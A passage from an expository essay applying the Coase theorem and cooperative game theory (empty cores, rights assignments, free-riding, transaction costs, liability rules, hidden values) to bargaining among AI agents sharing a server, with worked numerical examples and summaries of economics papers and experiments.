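That figure depends on his assumption about the shares, for which there is no particular evidence. Shares are unlikely to be independent when the same technology determines what every pair can do. If all three pairs always had the same share, again with every value equally likely, the core would be empty whenever the share exceeded two-thirds, which would happen in one case out of three. The calculation also covers only three agents. It mainly shows that cases like the factory example are neither extremely rare nor typical.

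### Harm that agents can pass on

The laundry does not harm the factories that harm it. *On the Core of an Economic System with Externalities* (Shapley and Shubik, 1969) describes a garbage game in which every agent can harm any other. Each agent has one bag of garbage and must put it in somebody's yard. Each bag lowers the payoff of the yard's owner by 1.

With two agents, each dumps its bag on the other and ends with −1. Their total is −2 whatever they do, so neither can gain by a deal, and the division (−1, −1) is in the core. With three agents, any two can agree to dump both their bags on the third, who has only one bag to dump on them, so the pair gets −1 in total. A division in the core must therefore give every pair at least −1. Adding this up over the three pairs counts each agent twice, so twice the three agents' total would have to be at least −3. Their total is −3, and twice that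 is −6, so the core is empty.

The same argument works for any larger group of n agents. All but one can agree to dump on the agent left out, which leaves them with only its bag and a total of −1. To prevent this, a deal must give the agent left out at most −(n − 1). Any agent could be the one left out, so this limit applies to all of them, and their total can be at most −n(n − 1). But the agents have −n to share out, which meets that limit when n is 2 and exceeds it when n is larger.

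In this game the total is the same wherever the bags land, so every outcome is efficient and the agents lose only the time and effort they spend changing alliances. Robson's estimate excludes such cases because he considers only situations in which the agents could gain from a full agreement. The garbage game therefore shows that mutual harm can rule out a stable agreement, but not that it causes waste.

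Mutual harm does not always have this effect. In the earlier numerical example with three agents, a deal among all of them raises each agent's payoff from −30 to 2, for a total gain of 96. If only two agree to cut back to 6 and the third stays at 10, those two get −22 each, a combined gain of 16. That is only a sixth of the full gain, and the three pairs' shares add up to 50%, far below the limit of 200%. So no pair has a reason to break away from an equal deal. A single agent might still want to leave and free-ride on the others' restraint.

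The two cases differ in whether a coalition can choose whom it harms. In the garbage game, two allies can spare each other and dump on the outsider, whereas a burst of requests to a shared queue delays everyone, including allies. Gonzalez and Marciano call harm transferable when a deal with one victim can shift it to another. Their example is a rancher who agrees with one neighbour to graze his cattle only on the other neighbour's field. Some server permissions also let agents shift harm this way. An agent that can pay to reorder a queue moves one job forward by pushing particular other jobs back, and two agents with this permission could agree to push back only a third agent's jobs.

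Nakayama points out that the garbage game assumes nobody can keep out other people's garbage, and also studies a version in which a coalition can do so at a cost. An operator can provide this kind of protection by reserving some capacity for each agent that the others cannot use.

### One agent that harms many

Often one agent harms many others, as when its heavy job slows down a service that dozens of them use. In *The social cost problem, rights, and the (non)empty core*, Gonzalez, Marciano and Solal (2019) asked which assignments of rights guarantee a stable deal in such cases, whatever the gains and harms are. In their model, an assignment of rights specifies which coalitions may decide about the harmful activity among themselves.

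They found only two kinds of assignment that guarantee a non-empty core. Either the harmer has the right to act, or the victims as a whole have the right to stop it. Any assignment in between, such as one that requires the consent of a majority of the victims, leaves the core empty for some gains and harms.

An example from Techer (2020), *Stable agreements through liability rules*, shows why. An agent P chooses a level of activity x from 0 to 4 and gains 4√x. Each unit of activity harms victim V by 1.2 and victim W by 0.6. If all three agree, the best level is 1, which gives P 4 and does 1.8 of harm, for a total of 2.2. If P considers only itself and W, the best level is 4, which gives the two of them 8 − 2.4 = 5.6 but harms V by 4.8. If P considers only itself and V, the best level is 3, which gives the two of them about 3.3. The table applies the three-party test to this example, leaving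 out the separate divisions that Techer's full model has for each level of activity.

| Who can authorise P's activity | P and V | P and W | V and W | Sum (limit 4.4) | Stable deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P alone | 3.3 | 5.6 | −7.2 | 1.7 | Yes |
| P with W's consent | 0 | 5.6 | 0 | 5.6 | No |
| P with the consent of either victim | 3.3 | 5.6 | 0 | 8.9 | No |
| P with the consent of both victims | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

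When W's consent is enough, P and W can again make a deal at an outsider's expense by agreeing on a high level that harms V. When both victims must consent, such a deal needs the agreement of the victim it would hurt. When P needs no consent, the two victims can secure only −7.2 without P, because P would then go to level 4. This makes them willing to accept a deal.

A right held by V alone would pass the test in this example, since P and V can secure only 3.3 together. Gonzalez and colleagues look for assignments that work for every set of numbers, because whoever writes the rules may not know the numbers. An operator that knows more about its agents may find other assignments that work for them.

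The second result is that no assignment can guarantee both that some stable deal fully compensates the victims for the damage and that no single victim can veto an agreement everyone else has signed. Joint consent makes full compensation possible, but it gives every victim a veto. The only way to guarantee stability without a veto is to let P act freely, and then a stable deal has to give P at least the 8 that it could get alone. The three agents together have only 2.2 to share, so the victims must pay P to hold back instead of receiving compensation, and they end with a combined total of −5.8 or less.

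Which property matters more depends partly on the number of victims. With two, it may be reasonable to give each a veto so that both are compensated. With a hundred, one agent that is slow to reply or holds out for a larger payment can block a deal that the other 99 want.

Techer extends the result to quotas, under which P may act freely up to a fixed level but needs everyone's agreement to go beyond it. Server permissions usually take this form, such as a limit of ten requests a second. Techer proves that a stable deal exists whatever the quota. The only other assignments in his model that guarantee one are consent rules that leave the decision to the victims or to everyone together.

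A quota also reduces what the victims have to pay. With a quota of 2, P can get about 5.7 alone instead of 8. Techer gives a stable division in which P ends with 5.7, V with −2.3 and W with −1.2. The victims still pay for P to come down from 2 to 1, but they lose 3.5 in total, compared with at least 5.8 when P has no limit. An operator can therefore move wealth from the harmer to the victims by lowering the quota, without making the deal unstable. However, any one victim can block the harmer from exceeding the quota.

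These guarantees depend on Techer's assumption that a coalition considering leaving expects the remaining agents to respond in the way that hurts it most. A victim stays because it expects that leaving would cause P to run at full permitted capacity. If it instead expects the other victims to keep paying P to hold back, it can leave and still be protected. Techer notes that the core may then be empty even with a quota.

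### What people did in experiments

Earlier experiments found that groups of up to 38 people bargained about as efficiently as pairs, so large numbers alone do not seem to prevent agreement. *Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem* (Aivazian, Callen and McCracken, 2009) tested whether an empty core does, varying both whether the core was empty and how property rights were assigned. When the core was empty, participants reached inefficient agreements significantly more often and went through significantly more rounds of cycling, especially when rights were ill-defined. The paper concludes that suitable property rights can help resolve the problem, as they do for the factories and the laundry.

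A later experiment shows the size of the effect more clearly. In *An Experimental Implementation of the Core*, Leng had groups of three bargain over 150 points, which they could earn only if all three agreed. A pair could earn a smaller amount, and a player in no agreement earned nothing. Leng ran two games at each level of pair values. The core was empty whenever the values of the three pairs added up to more than 300, twice what the full group could earn.

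| Sum of the pairs' values | Games in which all three agreed | Share of the 150 points earned |
|---|---|---|
| 330 (empty core) | 14% and 7% | 74% and 76% |
| 300 | 43% and 25% | 84% and 84% |
| 270 | 76% and 41% | 93% and 86% |
| 180 | 90% and 90% | 93% and 92% |

Raising each pair's value by 10 points, which raised the total from 300 to 330, cut three-way agreements by about two-thirds. This supports the theory, but the results do not change suddenly at 300. One stable division exists at exactly that total, yet most groups failed to agree on it. A deal seems to need some room for error, so an operator should not rely on one that barely passes the test.

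Participants reached an agreement in almost every game with an empty core, instead of renegotiating until time ran out. In the later periods, they took less than 20 seconds on average, faster than in any of the other games. Two players usually made a deal and the third got nothing. Tremewan and Vanberg (2015), in *The dynamics of coalition formation*, saw a similar pattern in groups of three that bargained in real time over repeated payments, each of which needed majority agreement. The most frequent agreement was an equal split between two players.

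In practice, an empty core may therefore lead to one agent being excluded, with no visible instability. Judging by the efficiency figures, the loss can be moderate, about a quarter of the available points in Leng's games. But Leng's excluded players only missed a gain. On a server, the two agents that agree may also harm the third, so the loss could be larger. As in the two-party experiments, a sense of fairness may also have kept people in some deals that programs would have broken.

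### Deals between pairs and deals among all

Two agents acting together can break up a good agreement, but agents that can make only two-party deals may never reach one. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (Lü, 2025) gives an example with three goods, which could equally be time slots on a server. Agent A holds the morning slot, B the night slot and C the evening slot, and they rank the slots as follows.

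| Agent | Holds | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Morning | Evening | Morning | Night |
| B | Night | Morning | Night | Evening |
| C | Evening | Night | Evening | Morning |

A wants C's slot, C wants B's, and B wants A's. No two agents will swap, because in each pair only one wants the other's slot. But if A takes the evening, B the morning and C the night, each gets its best slot.

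Money does not necessarily solve this. If an agent values its best slot at 2, its middle slot at 1 and its worst at 0, then in any swap between two agents, one gains 1 and the other loses 1, so there is no net gain to pay for the swap. If the best slot is worth 3, the same swap produces a net gain of 1, and a side payment can start the trading.

Foresight is another way out. B could accept C's evening slot, which it likes least, and then trade it to A for the morning. B would have to expect the second trade and trust A to make it. Lü proves that the agents always reach an efficient allocation if any number of them can sign a single agreement and they take every opportunity that benefits someone and hurts nobody. He acknowledges that this is almost true by definition, and his proof does not consider whether a coalition would want to break up the agreement.

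Overlapping harms can block two-party deals in a similar way. Suppose C has a job worth 8 that fails if either A or B floods the server, and flooding is worth 3 to each of them. C gains nothing by paying only one of them to stop, because the other will still make the job fail. If both stop, C gains 8 while A and B lose 6 in total, so a three-party deal is worth 2. C could pay A first and then approach B, but B could then demand almost the whole 8, and C might end up with a loss. C can avoid this with a contract that pays A and B 3.5 each only if both stop. This deal is stable because no pair can do better alone.

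With the factories and the laundry, the joint harm was larger than the sum of the separate harms, and pairs were strong enough to break up the full agreement. In this example, the joint harm is 8 and the separate harms add up to 16, so pairs can't achieve anything without the third agent. An operator that lets agents make conditional contracts with any number of parties would help here, but that would not by itself make a deal stable between the factories and the laundry.

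The order of deals also matters. *Commitment and (In)Efficiency* (Agranov and Elliott, 2016) studied a matching market in which people negotiated in pairs to find a partner and agree on terms. Outcomes were often inefficient because early agreements took people out of the market and changed the bargaining positions of those who remained. Efficiency improved significantly when participants could back out of their agreements.

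This complicates Coase's proposal. Penalties for leaving can protect an efficient agreement among all the agents, but the same penalties on an early two-party deal can lock in a poor outcome. The danger is smaller if the two agents can agree to release each other from their deal, since they can then replace it when an agreement with the third agent would benefit everyone.

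## Agents that stay out of the bargain

The factories and the laundry keep abandoning deals to make better ones. An agent can also gain by leaving a deal without making another, because it benefits from the remaining agents' restraint whether or not it has signed anything. This is called free-riding.

### Four agents on one server

In the earlier numerical example with four agents and h = 2, each unit of one agent's activity lowers the payoff of each of the other three by 2. Without a deal, every agent chooses an activity level of 10 and ends with a payoff of −10. Agents that make a deal take account of the harm they do to one another but not to outsiders, so if m agents agree, each cuts back to 10 − 2(m − 1).

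| Agents in the agreement | Level of each member | Payoff of each member | Payoff of each outsider | Total for all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | −10 | −40 |
| Two | 8 | −8 | −2 | −20 |
| Three | 6 | −2 | 14 | 8 |
| Four | 4 | 8 | – | 32 |

The full agreement is best for the group, but an agent that leaves while the other three carry on without it raises its gain from 8 to 14. Returning to 10 units adds 18. The other three stop counting the harm they do to it and increase from 4 to 6 units, which subtracts 12, for a net gain of 6.

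For any number of agents and any h, as long as all of them stay active, an agent that leaves an agreement of m members gains

h² × (m − 1)(m − 3) / 2.

This is zero when m is 3 and positive for every larger agreement, so no agreement of more than three agents is stable, however many share the server. A three-member agreement secures two-thirds of the possible gain with four agents, but only about 12% with ten agents and h = 1, because the other seven carry on at full activity. The limit is three because, in this example, harm per unit of activity is constant and each further cut in activity loses the agent slightly more than the last. Other assumptions would give other limits, but an agent generally has more reason to leave when it can benefit from the restraint of more agents.

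### What the others do next

These figures assume that the three remaining agents keep an agreement among themselves. If the whole agreement instead collapses when anyone leaves, and every agent goes back to 10, an agent that leaves alone gets −10 instead of 8. Two agents that left together would get −8 each, and three would get −2 each, so no coalition gains by leaving and the four-way deal is in the core.

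In the 1990s, the economists Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens built a version of the core on this idea for countries that pollute one another. A coalition that leaves expects each country outside it to act alone in its own interest, which is a milder response than the worst case that Techer assumes. Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme (2025), in *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities*, trace this expectation to Hart and Kurz (1983), who reasoned that an agreement made by the consent of all its members dissolves once some of them withdraw. Bonifacio and colleagues call such expectations myopic because an agent that holds them considers only the immediate result of leaving and ignores any later regrouping.

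In the four-agent example, regrouping makes an all-or-nothing clause ineffective. Under such a clause, the contract lapses unless all four agents keep to it. But if one leaves, the other three can still sign a new contract, and they would rather have −2 than −10. An agent that foresees this leaves anyway and gets 14.

The clause works if the three cannot make a smaller deal. An operator could ensure this by registering only contracts that every agent on the server has signed. But then one agent that has crashed, or whose principal has forbidden it to sign anything, keeps all the others at −10.

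If the agents deal repeatedly, the threat has some force even without such a rule. The three could refuse a smaller deal for a few rounds to bring the fourth back. Each of them loses 8 in every round of refusal but gains 10 more from each later four-way deal than from a three-way one, so a short refusal is worthwhile if it succeeds. The fourth agent loses 18 per round compared with signing, so it has good reason to give in unless it expects the others to do so first. It's hard to predict which side will give in, and until one does, all four stay at −10.

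### Bargaining only among those who turn up

The Coase theorem concerns voluntary bargains. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that earlier treatments had missed what "voluntary" involves. In their account, each party first decides by itself whether to take part, and then those that chose to take part bargain as Coase described. In a simple model of a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, they found outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient.

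An invented example shows how both can happen. Six agents would each gain 3 from a server upgrade that costs 10, and the agents that take part split the price. Three agents would not buy it, since it is worth only 9 to them together, but four would. If exactly four take part, each pays 2.5 and comes out 0.5 ahead. None of them will drop out, because the upgrade would then fall through, and neither of the other two will join, because they already get their 3 for free. This outcome is efficient, though unfair. But if every agent expects the others to stay out, nobody takes part, which is also an equilibrium.

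The efficient outcome is also fragile. If taking part uses just 0.6 worth of an agent's time and computing, the four would each lose 0.1 by buying an upgrade worth 18 to the group, so they stay out. Dixit and Olson report that even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium in their model.

In *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) consider two objections to this argument. The first is that if outsiders can't be kept from enjoying the good, property rights are incomplete and the theorem does not apply. The second is that an efficient equilibrium exists, so it is unclear why the parties would fail to coordinate on it. They answer both with an example in which the owner can exclude others, yet every equilibrium in which no party randomizes its choice is inefficient.

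Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together, each family ends with 8. Suppose instead that family A refuses to discuss the purchase, knowing that it can buy access from family B later at a price that splits the value of that access equally. Family B then ends with 4 if it lays the good cable and 5 if it lays the poor one, so it lays the poor one. Family A pays 10 for access worth 20 and ends with 10, which is better than 8. Each family therefore wants the other to buy the cable, but if both refuse, both get nothing.

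This depends on family A being able to ignore every offer until the cable is laid, while being unable to make an offer of its own during that time. Ellingsen and Paltseva regard the second condition as debatable, and the result depends heavily on it. If family A could offer 1.5 towards the better cable in advance, A would end with 10.5 and B with 5.5, and the waste would disappear. In their general model, staying out also requires a strong position in the later talks. With ten parties and a negligible fixed cost, the formula implies that one of them refuses to join the other nine only if it expects more than about 53% of the gain from later access.

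Ellingsen and Paltseva's later paper, *Confining the Coase Theorem* (2016), covers bargaining over actions in general. It assumes that individuals have the right to take any action and are free to make contracts about what they will do. It models the negotiation as a game and compares compulsory with voluntary participation. With two players, all the equilibria that meet the paper's consistency requirement are efficient in either case. With more than two players and voluntary participation, there are situations in which all such equilibria are inefficient, typically because some players abstain and the others provide too little of a public good. Restraint on a shared server is a public good in this sense. The result shows only that bargaining among more than two players can fail, although it is sometimes reported as if the Coase theorem held for just two.

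Ellingsen and Paltseva point out that free-riding can be avoided if individuals do not own all their actions. In the four-agent example, leaving is worth 14 only because the leaver has permission to go to 10 on its own. If nobody may act without the consent of all the others, an agent that refuses to sign leaves everyone at 0 and gives up its own 8. The difficulty with vetoes is that it can still hold out for a larger share, but it can't benefit from a deal it has not joined. The group could instead own the server's capacity, so that an agent loses its permission when it leaves. If the other three then ran at 6 each, the leaver would suffer 36 of harm and gain nothing.

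Medema reports another defence of the theorem, which treats free-riding as a "voluntary transaction cost" that the bargainers create themselves and that the theorem already assumes away. Like the objection about incomplete property rights, this defends the theorem by narrowing the cases it covers. Neither argument helps an operator that cannot direct the benefit of a shorter queue to particular agents.

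### Offers to match

Agents can also make restraint conditional without first deciding who belongs to an agreement. Suppose each of the four agents makes a binding offer to cut its own activity by one unit for every unit another agent chooses to cut. When one agent chooses to cut a unit, the other three each cut one too, which reduces the harm to the first agent by 6. That agent keeps cutting until cutting another unit would reduce the benefit from its own activity by more than 6, which happens at q = 4, the efficient level.

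An agent no longer gains by staying out. If one agent offers to match nobody while the other three keep their offers open, its own cuts still trigger cuts by the other three, so it still prefers to come down to 4. It ends with 8, the same as if it had made the offer.

Getting the offers started is difficult because an agent that is alone in offering to match ends up worse off. Each of the others cuts by 2, the lone matcher has to cut by 6, and it ends with −16 instead of −10. So its offer should take effect only once the others have made theirs. The server must also measure every agent's cuts from an agreed starting level, or an agent could claim to have cut from a level it never meant to reach.

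### When bargains with many parties work

The oldest version of this problem has one agent harming many. Suppose A's activity delays B, C and D. If B pays A to hold back, C and D also wait less, so each of the three would rather let the others pay. *Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2021) sets out when such a bargain splits into separate, efficient two-party bargains. Restraint must have no fixed cost, its cost and the damage must both rise linearly, and the polluter must have no market power over its victims.

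These conditions are not quite enough. Suppose each unit of A's activity is worth 3 to A and harms B, C and D by 2 each, and A will stop for any payment above 3. A ought to stop, because the total harm of 6 exceeds the gain of 3. But none of the three would pay more than 3 to avoid a loss of 2, and each would rather the other two paid. Each victim can bargain separately with A only if the restraint that victim buys benefits no one else. This would hold if A sent its requests to three machines and B, C and D each used a different one. On a single server, an operator could approximate this by giving the buyer the place in the queue that A gives up.

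A single buyer facing many sellers avoids the problem in another way, because it has no other beneficiary to wait for. The laundry that suffers from the smoke of two factories is an example. If factory A closes first, the laundry saves 7 and A loses 3; if B then closes, the laundry saves another 9 and B loses 8. If B closes first, the laundry saves 12, and then another 4 when A closes. In either order, each closure saves the laundry more than the factory loses, so the laundry can deal with each factory separately. According to Medema, it would do so if the factories had nothing to gain by merging.

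The mineral-water company at Vittel, in north-eastern France, was in a similar position. Nitrate from the surrounding farms threatened its springs, so it signed long-term contracts that paid farmers to farm less intensively. It was the only bottler with the brand at stake, so it couldn't expect anyone else to pay. There were many farmers, but each one who signed would reduce the threat somewhat even if a neighbour refused.

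The buyer can also be the party that does the harm. In 2002, American Electric Power bought all 90 houses in Cheshire, Ohio, after health concerns about fly ash from its coal-fired power plant, and all 221 residents left. Deryugina and colleagues report that it paid well above the market value and that nobody sued, though the town's lawyers had threatened to. In their view, the polluter solved the coordination problem, but the result may not have been efficient, because a lone buyer has power over the price. The high price does not rule out inefficiency, since the threat of a lawsuit may have raised it.

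Several parties sometimes manage to share the cost of paying a polluter to pollute less. A French potash company was the largest single source of chlorides in the Rhine, and the chlorides damaged farming and drinking water in the Netherlands. In 1972, four governments agreed to compensate the company for the profits it would lose by polluting less. France paid 30% of the cost, the Netherlands 34%, and Germany and Switzerland the rest. These last two countries had polluters of their own and preferred paying the French company to forcing their own firms to cut pollution. The negotiations were difficult, and the Netherlands at one point recalled its ambassador from France.

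Larger groups were less able to reach agreement in American oil fields, where companies pumping from the same reservoir would all gain by pumping less. Deryugina and colleagues summarise research by Libecap and Wiggins, who found that four or five companies could negotiate an agreement, ten to twelve could agree only to ask the state to intervene, and more than twelve reached no agreement. Free-riding would produce this pattern, but the companies also had unequal information, which made contracts harder, so these results cannot establish how much of the failure came from companies that preferred to stay out.

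### Firms that automate their customers' jobs

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) applies the same structure to companies that replace workers with AI. It models N identical firms that depend partly on workers' spending. Automating a task saves a firm s in labour costs, but the displaced worker spends less, and the firms together lose ℓ in sales. Competition spreads that loss evenly, so the firm that automates bears only ℓ/N. Each further task is harder to automate, at a rate k.

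A firm acting alone automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks. If M firms agree to maximise their joint profit, each automates (s − Mℓ/N)/k, and only an agreement among all N reaches the level that is best for the firms together. Automating more than that leaves both owners and workers worse off. In one of the paper's examples, there are seven firms, AI costs 30% of the wage, displaced workers recover 30% of their income, and workers spend half of their income on the firms' products. With k equal to the wage, firms acting alone automate 65% of tasks. If four of them agree, those four automate 50%, and if all seven agree, they automate 35%.

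Bargaining between a firm and its own workers only partly closes the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them, even if every worker had an AI agent to negotiate for them. Severance pay of 20% of the wage narrows the gap from 30 percentage points to about 21, because it makes automation more expensive and keeps up some spending. The rest of the harm falls on rival firms, which take no part in the negotiation.

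Firms could negotiate with one another instead, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that negotiation would fail even if it cost nothing. Each firm does best by automating at the higher rate whatever the others do, so each has an incentive to break any promise of restraint. They add that the harm is spread thinly over many firms, that rivals cannot verify how much a firm has automated, and that automation is hard to reverse, so later punishment cannot undo it.

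An incentive to break a promise doesn't by itself prevent bargaining. The two agents in the original example had the same incentive, and an enforced contract overcame it. The argument against bargaining among firms therefore depends on the claim that they can't write a binding contract, mainly because they can't verify one another's automation. But the paper's remedy, a tax on each automated task, also requires somebody to measure automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a tax authority can compel disclosure through payroll records and audits of purchases. But firms that wanted a deal could accept outside audits as one of its terms.

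But no contract can require an audit of a firm that has not signed it, and this supports their conclusion more strongly than the reason they stress. Their profit formula has the same form as the payoffs on the server, since each firm does a constant amount of harm to each of the others. So even if contracts were binding and easy to verify, a firm would gain by leaving any agreement among four or more firms if the rest kept to it. An agreement among all seven would need compulsory membership, or a credible threat that the other six would stop restraining themselves if one left.

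The size of the harm depends on what happens to the displaced workers. If they found work at the same pay, ℓ would be zero and the firms would have nothing to bargain about. If they found better-paid work, each firm's automation would benefit its rivals, and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely, because workers displaced in the past have suffered large and lasting earnings losses.

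## Costly bargaining, hidden values and starting permissions

Bargaining takes time and computation, and an agent seldom knows what a deal is worth to the other side. According to Medema, Coase used costless bargaining only as a means to an end in his article and spent about two-thirds of the text on the case where coordination is costly. A year earlier, writing about radio frequencies, Coase had accepted that large numbers of parties and incomplete information could make bargaining too expensive, which strengthened the case for regulation. When bargaining is costly, the starting permissions affect both the total value available to the agents and how it is divided.

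### When a deal costs more than it gains

In the example where only agent A does harm, the total payoff is 10 if A acts freely, 0 if B forbids A's activity, and 18 if A's activity is at the efficient level of 6. Suppose reaching any agreement costs the two agents c in total. They will bargain only if the deal raises the total payoff by more than c. The increase is 8 if A may act freely without a deal, and 18 if B may forbid A's activity.

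| Cost of bargaining | A may act freely | B may forbid A's activity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Deal, total 18 | Deal, total 18 |
| 5 | Deal, total 13 | Deal, total 13 |
| 10 | No deal, total 10 | Deal, total 8 |
| 20 | No deal, total 10 | No deal, total 0 |

When bargaining costs 10, the agents make a deal under the ban but not under free action, yet free action gives the higher total. Under the ban, the deal is worthwhile for the agents because it leaves them with 8 rather than 0, but they spend 10 to escape a rule that the operator could have avoided. An operator that judged rules by the number of deals would wrongly choose the ban.

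Free action does well here because the harm is moderate. If each unit of A's activity harmed B by 7 instead of 4, free action without a deal would give 50 − 70 = −20, and a ban would give 0. When bargaining would use up more value than a deal would add, the operator should choose the starting permission that gives the higher total without a deal. Here, that is free action if the harm is below 5 per unit and a ban if it is above 5.

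Operators can also choose something in between. If A may act up to a level s without B's consent, the total without a deal is

18 − (s − 6)² / 2.

A limit of 8 gives 16, even though it is two units too high. With a bargaining cost of 5, the agents would not renegotiate any limit between about 2.8 and 9.2, because the gain would be smaller than that cost. A roughly correct limit can therefore do better than a ban or free action followed by costly bargaining.

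### Costs that come before the talks

Those figures assume that the agents cover c out of the gains from their deal, but many costs arise before they reach one. Before it can make an offer, B may have to measure how long A's requests delay its work, and it can't recover the cost of measuring if the talks fail. In *Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem* (2006), the economists Luca Anderlini and Leonardo Felli showed that such costs can prevent deals even when the gains would exceed them.

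Suppose B alone has to spend 5 in advance, and the agents then split the gain equally. If A may act freely, the gain is 8 and B's share is 4, so B does not start, although the deal would have left 3 after costs. A has no reason to offer more during the talks, because B has already spent the money by then and will accept any share that beats no deal. If B may forbid A's activity, the gain is 18 and B's share is 9, so B spends the 5. The total after costs is then 13, compared with 10 under free action. The two rules did equally well at a cost of 5 when the agents could pay it out of the gain, but letting B forbid the activity is better when B has to pay in advance.

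A could promise beforehand to share B's expenses. Anderlini and Felli argue that the agents would have to negotiate this promise too, which has its own advance costs, so the same problem can block it. Neither agent has a reason to prepare if it expects the other not to, even if both would recover their costs by preparing. An operator can avoid some of this by preparing on every agent's behalf, for example by publishing queue times and a standard contract.

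### Charges in place of consent

The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed described an alternative to bargaining in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a property rule, A needs B's consent, so the two must agree on a price. Under a liability rule, A may act without consent but must pay compensation set by a court or an operator.

A fixed charge per unit affects A's choice the same way Pigou's tax does, but the money goes to B, and the agents do not need to bargain.

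| Charge per unit | A's level | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 32 | −16 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.5 | 9 | 13.5 |

A charge that misses the harm of 4 by 2 lowers the total by 2, and one that misses by 3 lowers it by 4.5, so the loss grows faster than the error. With a bargaining cost of 5, a property rule gives a total of 13 whoever holds the permission, and any charge between about 0.9 and 7.1 gives more. The usual lesson from Calabresi and Melamed is that liability rules suit cases where bargaining costs are high, and property rules suit cases where they are low. When they are low, the agents can also bargain to correct a bad charge. At a charge of 7, for example, moving from level 3 to level 6 would gain them 4.5 together.

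Liability rules can also protect the agent that does the harm, by letting B stop A without A's consent if B pays for what A loses. In 1972, for example, the Supreme Court of Arizona ordered a cattle feedlot to move away from a new housing development but made the developer pay for the move. The choice between the two kinds of liability rule depends partly on what the operator can measure, because charging A requires an estimate of the harm and compensating A requires an estimate of A's gain. A flat price would work badly for compensating A, since B would pay to stop A completely at any price below 4 per unit and would pay for nothing at any price above 4.

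Coase's objection to taxes applies here too. At a charge of 4, B ends with 0 whatever A does, so it has no reason to avoid the delay. The operator could preserve B's incentive by keeping the money, but then B would bear the harm. B also loses its right to refuse, so if the delay is worse for B than the operator thinks, B must accept too little. Under a property rule, it could have insisted on more.

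Website owners can already charge AI agents for reading their pages, through a feature from the internet company Cloudflare. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) describe the feature in *The Coasean Singularity?* and say it follows Pigou's reasoning. But the website owner, who bears the harm, sets the price and can presumably ask for more than the harm a visit causes. The arrangement is therefore closer to a property rule with a posted price than to a Pigouvian tax. It avoids negotiation but lets the owner price out visits that would have been worthwhile.

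### Permissions held for ransom

If A may act freely, B pays it between 8 and 16 to hold back. Payments like this can attract agents that have no other use for the permission. Suppose a newcomer with no work to do on the server threatens to send 10 units of activity, each of which costs it 1 and harms B by 4. Carrying out the threat would leave the newcomer with −10 and B with −40, so avoiding it saves them 50 in total. If B believes the threat and they split that gain equally, B pays 15.

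The newcomer then sends nothing, so the waste is what it spends to get into that position. If registering on the server costs 5, the newcomer makes a profit of 10, which gives others a reason to register too. B might eventually leave a server where it had useful work to do. The Coase theorem assumes a fixed set of parties, so it leaves out this loss.

B could refuse to pay, since the newcomer would lose 10 by carrying out its threat. Refusing works less well against an agent that threatens many others, because punishing one of them may persuade the rest to pay. A software agent can also make its threat more credible than a person could, for example by publishing code that sends the requests automatically unless payment arrives. Paying may not end the threats, because the same owner can return under other names. Shahidi and colleagues expect such fake identities to become harder to detect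 when agents carry out most online activity.

Whether the threat works depends on the rule. If the newcomer needs B's consent to act, it can't charge B for holding back. If it must pay B 4 per unit, carrying out the threat would cost it 50 and leave B fully compensated. An operator that prefers free action could allow it only for agents with a record of real use, but agents would then have a reason to send useless requests to build up that record.

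### When each agent hides what a deal is worth

Suppose A wants to run one job and needs B's consent. A's gain from the job and the harm to B are each equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and each agent knows only its own value. The job should run whenever the gain exceeds the harm, which happens half the time. But A does better by understating its gain, and B by overstating the harm.

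Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no bargaining procedure can fully overcome this problem. Whether the agents exchange offers or report to a mediator, no procedure brings about every worthwhile deal when the two values are independent, their possible ranges overlap, each agent acts in its own interest and may refuse to take part, and no outsider adds money.

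In the example, the best possible procedure lets the job run only if the gain exceeds the harm by at least 1/4. The agents then make a deal in 9/32 of all cases, or about 28%, instead of the 50% in which the gain exceeds the harm. The deals they miss are the least valuable ones, so they still capture 27/32 of the possible net gain, or about 84%.

One simple procedure achieves this. Both agents name a price at the same time, and if A's offer is at least as high as B's demand, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, an A with gain v and a B with harm h name

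A's offer = 2v/3 + 1/12 and B's demand = 2h/3 + 1/4.

If the gain is 0.8 and the harm is 0.6, A offers about 0.62 and B demands 0.65, so they miss a deal worth 0.2. Neither has made a mistake. By offering slightly less, A saves money in every deal that still goes through and loses only deals that would have left it with little.

This result depends on the overlap between the ranges of A's gain and B's harm. If A's gain were always above 0.6 and B's harm always below 0.5, a fixed price of 0.55 would allow every deal, and neither agent would gain by lying. An operator that knows of such a gap can set the price itself. An outsider could also pay the agents to be honest, as in some auctions, but it would have to spend money on worthwhile deals.

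The starting permission can also matter. In this example, the loss is the same whether B may forbid the job or A may run it unless B pays. But Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (1987) that shared ownership can make full efficiency possible. Suppose the job could run every day, and A has permission for only some of the days. An agent that does not know whether it will buy or sell days has less reason to misstate their value, because a lie that helps a buyer hurts a seller. With the same ranges of values, an efficient procedure exists if A starts with between about 21% and 79% of the days. An even split may therefore be useful to an operator even if the operator knows that one agent should end up with all the days.

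### Many agents with hidden values

George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite extended the problem to larger groups in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (1990). They found conditions under which the chance of agreement falls towards zero as the group grows, even though agreement would almost certainly be worthwhile.

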